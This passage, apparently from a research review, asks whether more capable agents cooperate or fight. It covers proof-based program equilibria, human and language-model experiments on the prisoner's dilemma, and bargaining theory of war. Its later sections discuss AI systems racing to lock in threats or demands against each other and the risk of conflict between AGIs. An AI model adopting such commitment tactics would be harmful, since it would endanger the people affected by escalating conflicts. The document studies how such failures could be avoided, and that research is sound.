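3. We have now shown that if S has a short proof, then p is true. This is what S states, so we have proved S.
4. Our proof of S mentions k only as a number, and even a large number takes few characters to write. A million, for example, takes seven digits. So if k is large enough, the proof of S counts as short.
5. S therefore has a short proof, and by step 3 the FairBots cooperate.

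Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, so it didn't show what a real program could do. Critch's version works because the length of the proof grows much more slowly than k. He also proved that two different programs will cooperate if each does so when it finds a proof that the other will, provided both search far enough and look at longer proofs when the other's code is longer.

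Searching "far enough" could be a serious obstacle, because the theorem doesn't give a value for k. A program that tried every 100-character string from a 30-character alphabet would have to check more than 10¹⁴⁷ strings. Real programs would need a much better way to search for proofs, or someone would have to supply the proof.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a simpler program that needs no proofs. It cooperates outright 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two of these programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulations cooperates outright. Every program in the chain then copies that choice. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a program that always defected would get 4 from this opponent 1% of the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.03, while cooperating would get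 it 3.

These results describe the programs that sensible owners could submit. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the results don't explain how an AI system could learn by itself to use such a program.

### Where the predictions conflict

The table applies each model to the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The last column shows what changes if every payoff is ten times as large but the players' abilities and costs stay the same.

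| Limit | One round | 100 rounds | With payoffs ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 99 states | Both defect | Both can cooperate throughout | No change |
| Counting costs 2 points | Both defect | Both can cooperate throughout | Counting now pays, so tit-for-tat is no longer stable |
| Level-2 reasoning, with tit-for-tat as level 0 | Both defect | Both cooperate for 98 rounds | No change |
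| Noise with λ = 1 | Each cooperates 27% of the time | Mistakes keep interrupting cooperation | In one round, each cooperates about once in 22,000 games |
| Readable programs that can search far enough | Both can cooperate | Both can cooperate | No change |

Raising the payoffs can therefore help distinguish the models. If people cooperate less when the payoffs are larger, the cause is more likely to be noise or the effort of thinking than a fixed limit on memory or depth of reasoning.

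The models also make different predictions about the last few rounds. Players who can't count the rounds, or don't find it worthwhile, may cooperate even in round 100, while level-2 players stop after round 98. If players cooperate in round 100 because they aren't counting, Halpern and Pass's counter should end that cooperation. It should make no difference to level-2 players, who already know which round it is.

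The results differ most on whether agents cooperate more as they become more capable. If two players have 99 states each and both play tit-for-tat, giving both one more state means tit-for-tat is no longer an equilibrium, though with enough rounds they might cooperate in a more complicated way. Each extra level of reasoning also removes a round of cooperation. But two FairBots defect if they can search only for very short proofs, and cooperate once they can search for longer ones. To predict whether a cleverer agent will be more cooperative, we therefore need to know what it has become better at and whether others can see how it decides.

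Several of the models also allow more than one outcome. Players with 50 states can cooperate for 100 rounds or defect for 100 rounds, and both are equilibria. The bounded learners that Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer describe can also settle into either pattern. To narrow down the possibilities, we need to know something about the players' history or expectations.

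## Checking the predictions against people and language models

In theory, whether more capable agents cooperate more depends on what they are better at. A simple explanation that would cover many cases is that ability helps players find what the game rewards, which is defection in a prisoner's dilemma played once and usually cooperation in one repeated many times. If so, more capable players should cooperate more in repeated games and less in single ones. Experiments on people support the prediction about repeated games fairly well, but the evidence on single games is weaker. Language models often don't act on what they can work out.

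### Abler people in repeated games

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) combined 36 studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma run at universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every additional 100 points in their school's average score on the SAT, an American college admission test. Jones had no scores for individual players, and students at selective universities may also be richer or have more reason to trust their classmates. A school's average is therefore weak evidence about how a person's own ability affects cooperation.

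In *Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, 2014), students at George Mason University played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner and later took Raven's test, in which people complete visual patterns. In each round, both players got $1 if they both cooperated and 25 cents if they both defected. If only one defected, that player got $1.50 and the other got nothing. Both players cooperated in only 22% of rounds, but pairs with a higher average Raven's score cooperated more. Individuals with higher scores were also more likely to keep cooperation going in round 2.

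Everyone knew the game would end after round 10, so two perfect reasoners would have defected throughout and earned $2.50 each, while cooperating throughout would have earned them $10 each. The more able pairs moved away from the equilibrium and towards the larger sum. The explanation fits this result only if "what the game rewards" means what pays against the partners people actually meet, who rarely reason back from the last round.

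A player's own ability predicts cooperation less well than the pair's average ability does. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues review several experiments that found no clear link between a person's ability and how often that person cooperated. This isn't very surprising, since an able player whose partner keeps defecting should defect too. The evidence on pairs is also uneven. A 1974 experiment with 150 rounds found a correlation of 0.1 between a pair's average ability and its rate of joint cooperation. A 1999 experiment with 100 rounds found a correlation of 0.31, but its players were twins playing against each other, and twins have other reasons to trust each other.

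Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave Raven's test to students at the University of Warwick, then invited them back two days later in groups with similar scores. They didn't tell the students how the groups were chosen. The students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one partner after another for 45 minutes. Each game had a 75% chance of continuing after every round, so it lasted four rounds on average. Each player got 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the other player got 12.

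The more able and less able groups cooperated about equally in their first few games. Cooperation then rose to 80–90% in the more able groups but stayed at about 40% in the others.

The less able players were more likely to defect right after a round in which both had cooperated. Defecting gains a player 2 points at once but loses 23 in every later round if the partner retaliates permanently. Proto and colleagues compare these lapses to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. They model the lapses with the formula for noisy choices from the previous section, letting λ, the precision of choice, rise with ability. A small difference in how often players lapse can lead to a large difference in cooperation, because each lapse gives the partner a reason to defect.

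The two groups cooperated equally in the stag hunt, which offers no such temptation. Two players who hunt a stag together get 48 each, and one who goes after a hare instead gets only 25. Ability made a difference only in games where players had to pass up a small immediate gain in every round.

Proto and colleagues also estimate that a person of any given ability earned about 3 points less per round in a low-scoring group than in a mixed one. In mixed groups, both higher and lower scorers cooperated more as the session went on, possibly because the higher scorers punished defection more reliably, which taught the others not to defect.

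### When the game is likely to end soon

Proto and colleagues also ran sessions in which each game had only a 50% chance of continuing after each round, so games lasted two rounds on average. Cooperation was low whatever the players' scores, except in one session of abler players, where it rose. Abler people therefore don't cooperate simply because they like to.

But defection isn't clearly better in these shorter games. Suppose every partner either cooperates until betrayed or always defects, and a player has to choose between the same two strategies.

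| | Partner cooperates until betrayed | Partner always defects | Share of cooperative partners needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **75% chance of continuing** | | | 16% |
| Cooperate until betrayed | 192 | 87 | |
| Always defect | 125 | 100 | |
| **50% chance of continuing** | | | 38% |
| Cooperate until betrayed | 96 | 37 | |
| Always defect | 75 | 50 | |

The last column shows how many partners must be cooperative before cooperating earns more on average. A player in the longer games should cooperate even if five partners in six always defect. In the shorter games, cooperating earns more if two partners in five are cooperative, and two players who cooperate earn almost twice as much as two who don't. The explanation therefore correctly predicts less cooperation in the shorter games, but it doesn't account for why most of the abler groups failed to reach the better outcome. They may have given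 up on cooperating after meeting too many defectors early.

### Taking memory away from people

All these studies relied on people's existing ability, so something else that goes with high scores could explain the results. Researchers can get around this by having people remember something else while they play. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe an experiment by Duffy and Smith (2012), in which four players repeated a prisoner's dilemma while remembering either a two-digit or a seven-digit number. The players with the shorter number cooperated somewhat more in the early rounds, though the evidence for this was weak, and then switched to defection faster in the last five. We would expect this from people who see that cooperation benefits them at first but stops benefiting them near the end.

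Milinski and Wedekind (1998) made players stop for a memory game between rounds. The interruptions made them worse at recalling earlier rounds and less likely to use win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy of repeating a move that turned out well and changing one that didn't. This strategy requires remembering one's own last move as well as the partner's. The players who used it cooperated more and earned more.

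These experiments don't support the idea that people cooperate for the same reason as the finite automata of the previous section, which couldn't count the rounds. Taking away some of people's memory mostly made them worse at reciprocating. The only result that resembles the automata is that cooperation collapsed faster at the end among players with more memory to spare.

### Knowing who is cleverer

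Players in most experiments know nothing about their partners. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023), 100 people in Germany played the prisoner's dilemma with the Warwick payoffs and a 75% chance of continuing. Some saw on the screen their own Raven score and a narrow range containing their partner's score. The others saw a blank space.

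Showing the scores cut the odds that a player would start by cooperating by about 74%, which lowered the probability by about 12 percentage points. The effect was clearest among players who saw that they had the higher score, and it grew with the gap between the two scores. Their lower-scoring partners changed their behaviour less and lost about 2.3 points on average in the first round of each game.

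The higher scorers' distrust seems to have been a mistake. They didn't earn significantly more in those first rounds, and the lower scorers, if anything, used more cooperative strategies when they could see the scores. So ability didn't help the higher scorers find a more profitable strategy, but it gave their partners a reputation to live up to and gave the higher scorers a reason to doubt that lower scorers would manage to cooperate. The study had only six sessions for this game, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

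### Single games and hurried decisions

According to the explanation, more intelligent people should defect more when there is no next round. Kanazawa and Fontaine found this in *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game*. They had expected it because they thought more intelligent people would better understand the features of a laboratory game that make defection the more rewarding choice.

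An experiment by Burks and colleagues (2009) suggests otherwise. Trainee truck drivers played one round of a game in which two people each had $5. The first could send the second all $5 or nothing, and the experimenter doubled anything sent. The second could then send back up to $5, which the experimenter also doubled. A second player who cares only about money keeps everything, so the first should send nothing. Drivers with higher Raven scores were more likely to send the $5. This could have been a good bet if they expected enough in return, but as second players they also returned more to people who had sent them the $5, which could only lose them money. The explanation doesn't account for this unless the higher scorers valued returning a favour for its own sake.

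Researchers can also test single games by changing how long people think. David Rand and colleagues reported in 2012 that people gave more to a common pot when they decided quickly. In their game, four people each decide how much money to put in, and the experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally, so each dollar returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it. Rand and colleagues concluded that people are generous by intuition and that reflection makes them selfish.

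In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published 21 replications by different laboratories, which asked some people to decide within ten seconds and others to wait at least that long. When the researchers counted everyone, the hurried group gave 0.4 percentage points less than the group that waited. In Rand and colleagues' data, analysed the same way, the hurried group gave 8.6 points more. About two thirds of the hurried group in the replications missed the deadline. When the researchers left out everyone who broke the time limits, the hurried group appeared to give 10 points more. But leaving people out undoes the random assignment. For example, people who took longer to understand the game would drop out of the hurried group but stay in the other, and they might have given less at any speed.

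The replications give no good reason to think that a few more seconds make people selfish. They are weaker evidence about the effect of ability, because waiting ten seconds doesn't give anyone a better understanding of the rules.

### Language models that reason before choosing

Researchers can switch a language model's reasoning on or off, or at least compare models that reason with similar ones that don't. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models from 2024 and early 2025 play single games, 100 times each. The public goods game was the one with the doubled pot. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

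| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation fell in OpenAI's and Google's models, as the explanation predicts for single games. But the companies also trained their reasoning models differently, so o1 differs from GPT-4o in more than time to think, and the training could have changed how the models treat other players. Claude is the only model in the table that lets users turn on thinking in the same model, and it still cooperated almost every time with thinking on. DeepSeek-V3 also fits the explanation poorly, because it hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning.

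Li and Shirado also used a single model, GPT-4o, and had it work through the public goods game in steps. Its cooperation rate fell from 96% with no intermediate steps to 33% with fifteen. Using one model avoids the problem of different training, but GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". A model that follows such steps may defect because one of them is to protect its own interests.

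They then ran the public goods game for ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o players finished with 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players with 740. In mixed groups, o1 players earned more than GPT-4o players, but the more o1 players a group had, the less its members earned. However, Li and Shirado did not tell the models that the game would repeat, in case the models recognised it from the research literature. They wrote in the prompt only that future interactions were uncertain. A player that thinks each round may be the last has good reason to defect, at least until it notices that the game is continuing.

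In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a richer game for 15 rounds. Seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a pot, which grew by 60% before it was shared out. They could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. Models without special training in reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, while OpenAI's reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6.

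One of those reasoning models, o3-mini, allows a fairer comparison because it has three settings for reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest setting to 11.1 at the middle and 12.6 at the highest. More reasoning went with more cooperation, the reverse of what the comparison between models suggests and what the explanation predicts for a repeated game.

But the players on the highest setting did worst. They earned 554 tokens over the game, compared with 660 on the lowest setting and 600 if nobody had contributed anything. They contributed 15 or more tokens about two thirds of the time and 5 or fewer nearly a third of the time, and they punished almost as often as they rewarded. Each punishment takes one token from the punisher and three from the target. So extra thought made them contribute more but didn't help them find what the game rewarded.

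### Changing the game

If ability helps players find the strategy that scores best, then changing which strategy scores best should change the behaviour of capable models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. The researchers told all the models, most of which were released in 2025, to maximise their own points.

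In single games, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the oldest model, GPT-4o, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Li and Shirado found that models with reasoning cooperated less than models without it, but that gap has largely closed because the models without reasoning now defect too. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that companies may now train all their models on text that reasoning models produced.

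They then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. One arrangement is a contract that makes a lone defector give the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating always brings 2, so both should cooperate. Another lets players delegate their choice to a mediator, which cooperates for both if both delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 points by also delegating but only 1 by defecting, so delegating is the better choice.

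The table gives the models' average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earn more become more common.

| Arrangement | Score | After better earners spread |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 7 | 2 |
| Same partner, 80% chance of another round | 59 | 99 |
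| New partners, who can see one's recent moves | 32 | not tested |
| The same, with the moves of earlier partners' partners | 23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

This is the best evidence for the explanation among language models, because the same models defected in single games and cooperated much more once cooperation benefited them. When they explained their choices, the most common reason was still their own gain. GPT-4o also fits the explanation, since it was the most cooperative model when cooperation didn't benefit it, yet scored only 24 with a mediator, while every other model scored at least 58. Reasoning itself made little difference. When Gemini 3 Flash repeated the game with the same partner, it scored 63 with reasoning and 65 without it.

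Reputation is the exception. Tewolde and colleagues proved that all these arrangements can support full cooperation if further rounds are likely enough, but with changing partners the models got less than a third of the way to full cooperation. They were less willing to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated with someone else than with one who had no record. Always defecting is also an equilibrium under every arrangement, so the models weren't necessarily making an error. Still, the game's rewards alone can't explain why the models did so much better with one kind of reward than with another.

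### How much history a model sees

Memory should help players cooperate, since nobody can punish a betrayal they can't remember. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds players could see, from none to 80. They tested seven language models, each playing against copies of itself in four games. After every round, the game had a 99% chance of continuing, up to 500 rounds. The researchers told the models about this chance and asked them to aim for long-term rewards.

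| Rounds visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 99% | 92% | 36% | 17% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods game | 0% | 73% | 75% | 50% | 13% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, public goods game | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Seeing one round of history usually raised cooperation a lot, as the theory of repeated games predicts. Longer histories then reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other 10, cooperation stayed at 95% or more however long the history grew.

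The decline appears to have happened because the models, unlike a tit-for-tat player, kept reacting to old betrayals in the 80 rounds they could read. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of those rounds in one game with invented records of cooperation, cooperation recovered substantially, though the text was just as long. Counting down to the last round cannot explain the decline, because the players could not foresee when these games would end.

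Written reasoning often made this worse. In one game, Llama 3.3 cooperated in every round when it gave its choice without reasoning, but in only 7% of rounds when it first reasoned about the 80 rounds. Liu and colleagues picked that game because reasoning did the most harm there for this model, so the typical effect is smaller.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about the long run. All the examples came from the public goods game, but with 80 rounds visible, the model's cooperation rose in every game: from 50% to almost 100% in the public goods game, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, and from 17% to 96% in another game. They chose the examples for their style of reasoning rather than their final move, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to reason about the long run or only to cooperate.

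The explanation doesn't fit these results if we count a longer history as greater ability. An agent that could ignore the extra rounds would lose nothing by seeing them, and the 99% chance of continuing gave it a strong reason to forgive. But the longer history gave most of these models more information without making them better at using it.

### Models that cooperate anyway

Other results show newer models cooperating readily. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked each of four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. The strategies then competed in simulated populations of 12 players, in which the more successful types spread. When the populations started with equal numbers of each type, the cooperative type took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral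 type did in the other two.

Because the models wrote each type of strategy on request, this result shows which strategies succeed rather than which ones the models would choose. It also depends on the conditions. When 8 of the 12 players started out aggressive and every move had a 10% chance of going wrong, the aggressive type won between 52% and 77% of the time. In a later study of populations of hundreds, Willis and colleagues, who designed the method, found that newer models produced worse outcomes.

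One detail does support the explanation. Claude's first aggressive strategies earned 1 point a round against one another, the payoff for mutual defection. After Claude criticised and rewrote them, they earned 2.4, which these payoffs allow only if the strategies cooperated nearly half the time or more. Further thought led Claude towards cooperation, which is a good strategy in a game of 1,000 rounds, even though it had been told to be aggressive.

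A model might also cooperate because it was trained on text saying that tit-for-tat does well in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues suspect something similar, since their models did best in that game, which is common in training text. In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, some prompts disguised the game as a situation such as a trade negotiation, and the cooperative type still won most often for all four models. This is only a partial check, because a model could recognise the game through the disguise.

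Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a less familiar game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* and found cooperation that benefited nobody. Six players start with 40 units each and can each put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends up below 120 units, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have kept. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, players in a group that contributes nothing keep 4 units each on average, while those in a group that splits the 120 units equally keep 20 each. At a 10% risk, players who contribute nothing keep 36 each on average, so the group should let the pool fall short.

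Five models from different companies each played this game against copies of themselves. Four contributed about 20 units each, an equal share of the target, at every risk from 10% to 100%. The fifth, Grok 4.20, usually gave far more. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, which neither selfishness nor generosity can explain, because the money protected nothing and nobody else received it.

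When Huynh and colleagues asked separately which plan would earn more, three of the models mostly gave the right answer and changed it as the risk changed. But like the people with goal neglect, they didn't act on what they could state, and kept contributing the same amount.

The wording of the task mattered a great deal. The original prompt hadn't told the models what to aim for. Replacing words such as "disaster" with neutral ones made little difference, but telling the models that only their own final payoff mattered reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk from 20.9 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's from 20 to 1.4. Grok's barely changed. This may partly explain why these models look so much more generous than the ones in *CoopEval*, which were told to maximise their own points.

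Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna responded strongly to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 units at a 10% risk and 20.1 at a 90% risk. Watching a model play under the instructions it will really have is therefore a safer way to predict what it will do in a game than asking it for the best move.

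## Predicting when limited agents will fight

Unlike the players in a prisoner's dilemma, two countries that claim the same island can usually strike a deal before they act, yet they sometimes go to war. Fearon (1995) treats this as the central puzzle about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so whatever division of the island a war would bring, both countries would do better to agree on it without fighting.

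### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 10 in damage. A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. A prefers to settle if it gets more than 50, and B does too if A gets less than 70, since that leaves B more than 30. So every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both sides than a fight.

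This set of agreements is the bargaining range. If the prize counts as 1, A's chance of winning is p, and the two sides' costs of fighting are c_A and c_B, the range for A's share runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the total cost of fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

An explanation of a war has to show why the sides didn't settle. People often cite the attacker's expected gain, but that isn't enough, because A expects to gain 50 from war here and would gain 60 from a settlement in the middle of the range. Fearon found three obstacles that could stop even perfect reasoners from settling: private information that a side has a motive to lie about, promises that nobody can enforce, and a prize that the sides can't divide.

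### Why perfect reasoners might fight

Suppose A doesn't know how much B would lose by fighting. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B would lose 10 and a 70% chance that it would lose 30. In the first case B will accept any demand up to 70, and in the second any demand up to 90. If A demands 70, B will certainly accept. If A demands 90, it has a 70% chance of getting 90 and a 30% chance of a war worth 50 to it, for an average of 78. A therefore demands 90 and accepts a 30% risk of war.

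Asking B wouldn't help, because if B would lose 30, it would gain by saying it would lose 10. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A warning is more convincing if it is backed by a step too burdensome for a bluffer, such as mobilising an army, but such steps can themselves bring war closer.

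Sides that know everything about each other may still fight if one of them is growing stronger. Suppose a prize pays 100 this year and 100 next year. A war costs each side 10, and the winner takes all the remaining payments. A has a 30% chance of winning a war today, but an 80% chance next year. If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If B waits, A can demand 90 next year, because B would then expect only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 from a war. Even if A gives up all of this year's payment, B gets only 110 by waiting, so B attacks. Both sides would prefer a deal that gives B 70 each year, since B would get 140 rather than 130 and A would get 60 rather than 50. But nothing can make A keep that deal once it is stronger.

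An advantage from striking first can have the same effect. Suppose A wins 75% of the time if it attacks and 45% of the time if B does. A will hold back only if a settlement gives it at least 65, and B only if A gets no more than 55. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out peace by themselves, but smaller ones narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept and make the other obstacles harder to overcome.

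A prize that the sides can't divide, such as a throne, is the least convincing of Fearon's obstacles. The sides can compensate each other or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that an indivisible prize is a case of the commitment problem. A draw that gives A a 60% chance of the prize is worth 10 more to each side than a war with the same odds, but the loser of the draw can still attack because the sides have no way to enforce the result.

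Powell also thinks that researchers have relied too much on private information to explain war. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually know each other's strength. Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. And a side may prefer to fight a war rather than pay forever for an army to deter it.

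### What limited reasoning adds

Two perfect reasoners with the same information would agree on A's chance of winning, but real military analysts may disagree because a war is too complicated for them to work out. Fearon classes such disagreements as examples of bounded rationality and cites Simon's 1955 paper on the subject.

Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 80%, while B puts A's chance at 50%. A will insist on at least 70, and B will let A have at most 60, so they can't find a split that both prefer to fighting. In general, the range disappears when A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than the total cost of fighting, which is 0.20 of the prize here. If both are pessimistic about winning, the range gets wider.

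More computing makes large disagreements rarer. Suppose A's true chance of winning is 60%, and each side estimates it by running its own independent simulations of the war, ignoring any information in the other side's offers. The table shows how often their estimates would leave no settlement that both prefer to fighting.

| Simulations per side | Total cost of fighting is 20 | Total cost of fighting is 4 |
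|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.15% | 26% |
| 1,000 | practically never | 3% |

Smaller losses from fighting can cancel the benefit of better forecasts. If those losses fall to a fifth of their previous level, the sides need about 25 times as many simulations to be equally safe. Agents that get better at predicting wars may also get better at waging them with smaller losses, and we can't tell from the table which effect would be larger.

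A shared estimate prevents this kind of war, even if the estimate is inaccurate. Two sides that pool their simulations have nothing to disagree about. If both trust the same faulty simulator, they will still settle, though one will get a worse deal than it could have had. A side can also learn from the bargaining, because a rival that turns down a generous offer has probably seen encouraging results.

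More simulations don't help if each side's simulator is biased in its own favour. Suppose each simulator overestimates its owner's chance of winning by 11 percentage points. The two sides' estimates then differ by 22 percentage points on average, which is slightly too much for them to settle. With 10 simulations each, they fight about 59% of the time, because random errors sometimes offset the bias. With 1,000 each, they fight about 81% of the time.

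Limited agents can also overlook a settlement. If A and B consider only giving the whole prize to one side or splitting it equally, A has no reason to settle, because it expects fighting to be worth exactly half the prize. To settle, they need to think of an option that gives A more, such as a 60–40 split or an equal split plus a payment to A. A deadline makes them more likely to miss such options, because it leaves less time to look for them as well as to estimate the odds. An agent in a hurry may also make a threat before working out what will happen if the threat fails.

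### Races to commit

An agent may deliberately choose to make a threat early. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who care only about consequences will want to commit before their rivals do, and therefore before they have thought enough. In one example, two AI systems each decide to punish anyone who bullies them, but they use slightly different rules for what counts as a fair share. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and neither can back down.

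The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, works on this problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out the group's plans and gives the example of two AIs that can each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource. Because each AI takes time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

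Locking in a high demand can be a sensible gamble. Suppose an AI that demands 60 gets 60 if its rival demands 40, but only 10 if both demand 60 and fight. An AI that demands 40 is sure to get it. Demanding 60 is worth more on average if the chance that the rival also demands 60 is below 40%. If both AIs think the chance is 30%, both demand 60 and each gets 10. More computing may not improve their estimates, because each is trying to predict a rival that is trying to predict it.

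Agents could limit the damage by refusing excessive demands more often the larger the excess. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested accepting unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose A and B are dividing 100, and both get nothing if B refuses A's demand. B thinks an equal split is fair, but A demands 60. If B accepts slightly less than five times in six, A averages just under 50 and gains nothing by asking for more than half. If A demands only 51 because its idea of fairness differs a little from B's, B can accept about 98% of the time, so a small disagreement does little harm.

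*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) takes a similar approach to dividing a pie between superintelligent systems (ASI). Each side commits to a share without looking at the other's commitment, then destroys part of what the other takes if the two demands total more than 100%. Under the proposed penalties, two sides that each demand 51% end up with 47% each. By the same arithmetic, two that each demand 60% end up with 20% each.

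The post argues that careful agents would choose demands that nearly match, since they have no reason to hurry as long as neither looks at the other. But its author soon found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent gains by making an exception to give in to any rival that locked in its demand without knowing about the exception. Rivals that commit without thinking would then win, and the race to commit could start again.

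### Would more capable agents avoid costly fights?

An optimist can argue that war wastes resources, so two sufficiently capable agents would find a way to divide what they save by not fighting. The simulation table supports part of this. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), adds that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) might overcome obstacles that keep people from making such deals. An AGI could let a rival inspect a copy of itself, which would make lying harder. Two AGIs could also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. In the example with yearly payments, that successor could pay B its 70 next year even though A would by then be stronger.

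Agents that can predict a war's outcome could use the prediction instead of fighting. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes two countries that let a simulator they both trust decide who gets a disputed territory. If one country wins 60% of simulations, a single random run gives it the same chance of getting the territory as a real war would, without the damage.

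DiGiovanni's agenda covers a broader class of such remedies, called safe Pareto improvements. These change how agents bargain so that every side ends up better off, whatever strategy it started with. For example, the two AIs that demanded 60% could agree beforehand to replace any fight with a simulated one. Both could keep their demands without losing bargaining power. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (2024) reports a proof that agents who can see enough of each other's workings have reasons of their own to avoid the worst bargaining failures. If all sides adopt the strategies in the proof, each gets at least as much as it would from the trade it likes least.

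However, Clifton doesn't think capability is enough to prevent conflict. Agents may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor. Even an agent that can do all of this may hesitate to spend time making itself transparent while a rival is arming. There may also be limits that no agent can escape. A rival may never be able to check what a complex civilisation says about its willingness to fight if the only way to do so is to run a computationally demanding simulation of it. Someone also has to verify that a copy offered for inspection is genuine.

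Being better at making commitments can even increase the danger of conflict. Transparency makes some threats more attractive, just as a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it. Clifton warns that a partial improvement in credibility could lead agents to make and carry out more threats. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* concludes that credible commitments and disclosure can't by themselves prevent conflicts caused by poor coordination or a taste for conflict.

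Even a mild taste for conflict can shrink the bargaining range. Suppose A and B each count every unit the other gets as a loss of half a unit to themselves. The range then shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63. If they count it as a loss of a full unit, the only split left gives A exactly 60, which is no better for either of them than fighting. Clifton points out that developers could produce such preferences by accident if they select AI systems for beating their opponents rather than for doing well.

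Greater capability should therefore reduce wars caused by chance errors in forecasting, provided that the expected losses from fighting don't fall much. It will reduce other wars only if agents learn to verify and enforce promises before they learn to exploit a lead. Critics of the commitment-race argument have shown that careful agents could avoid disaster, but they haven't shown that agents under pressure would be careful.

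### Evidence from people

Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. These estimates added up to almost 150%. With beliefs that far apart, a settlement could have satisfied both sides only if they expected to lose, between them, at least about half the value of the prize by fighting. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but Russia made no real concessions.

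Much of the disagreement came from Japan's better intelligence, which it couldn't share without weakening its attack, so the case doesn't show that the two sides would have disagreed with the same evidence. A 1995 experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues shows that the two sides in a lawsuit can disagree even when they have the same evidence. Pairs of people read the same documents about a road accident, then bargained as plaintiff and defendant over a payment of up to $100,000. Delay cost both of them money, and if they failed to agree, a judge's award settled the case.

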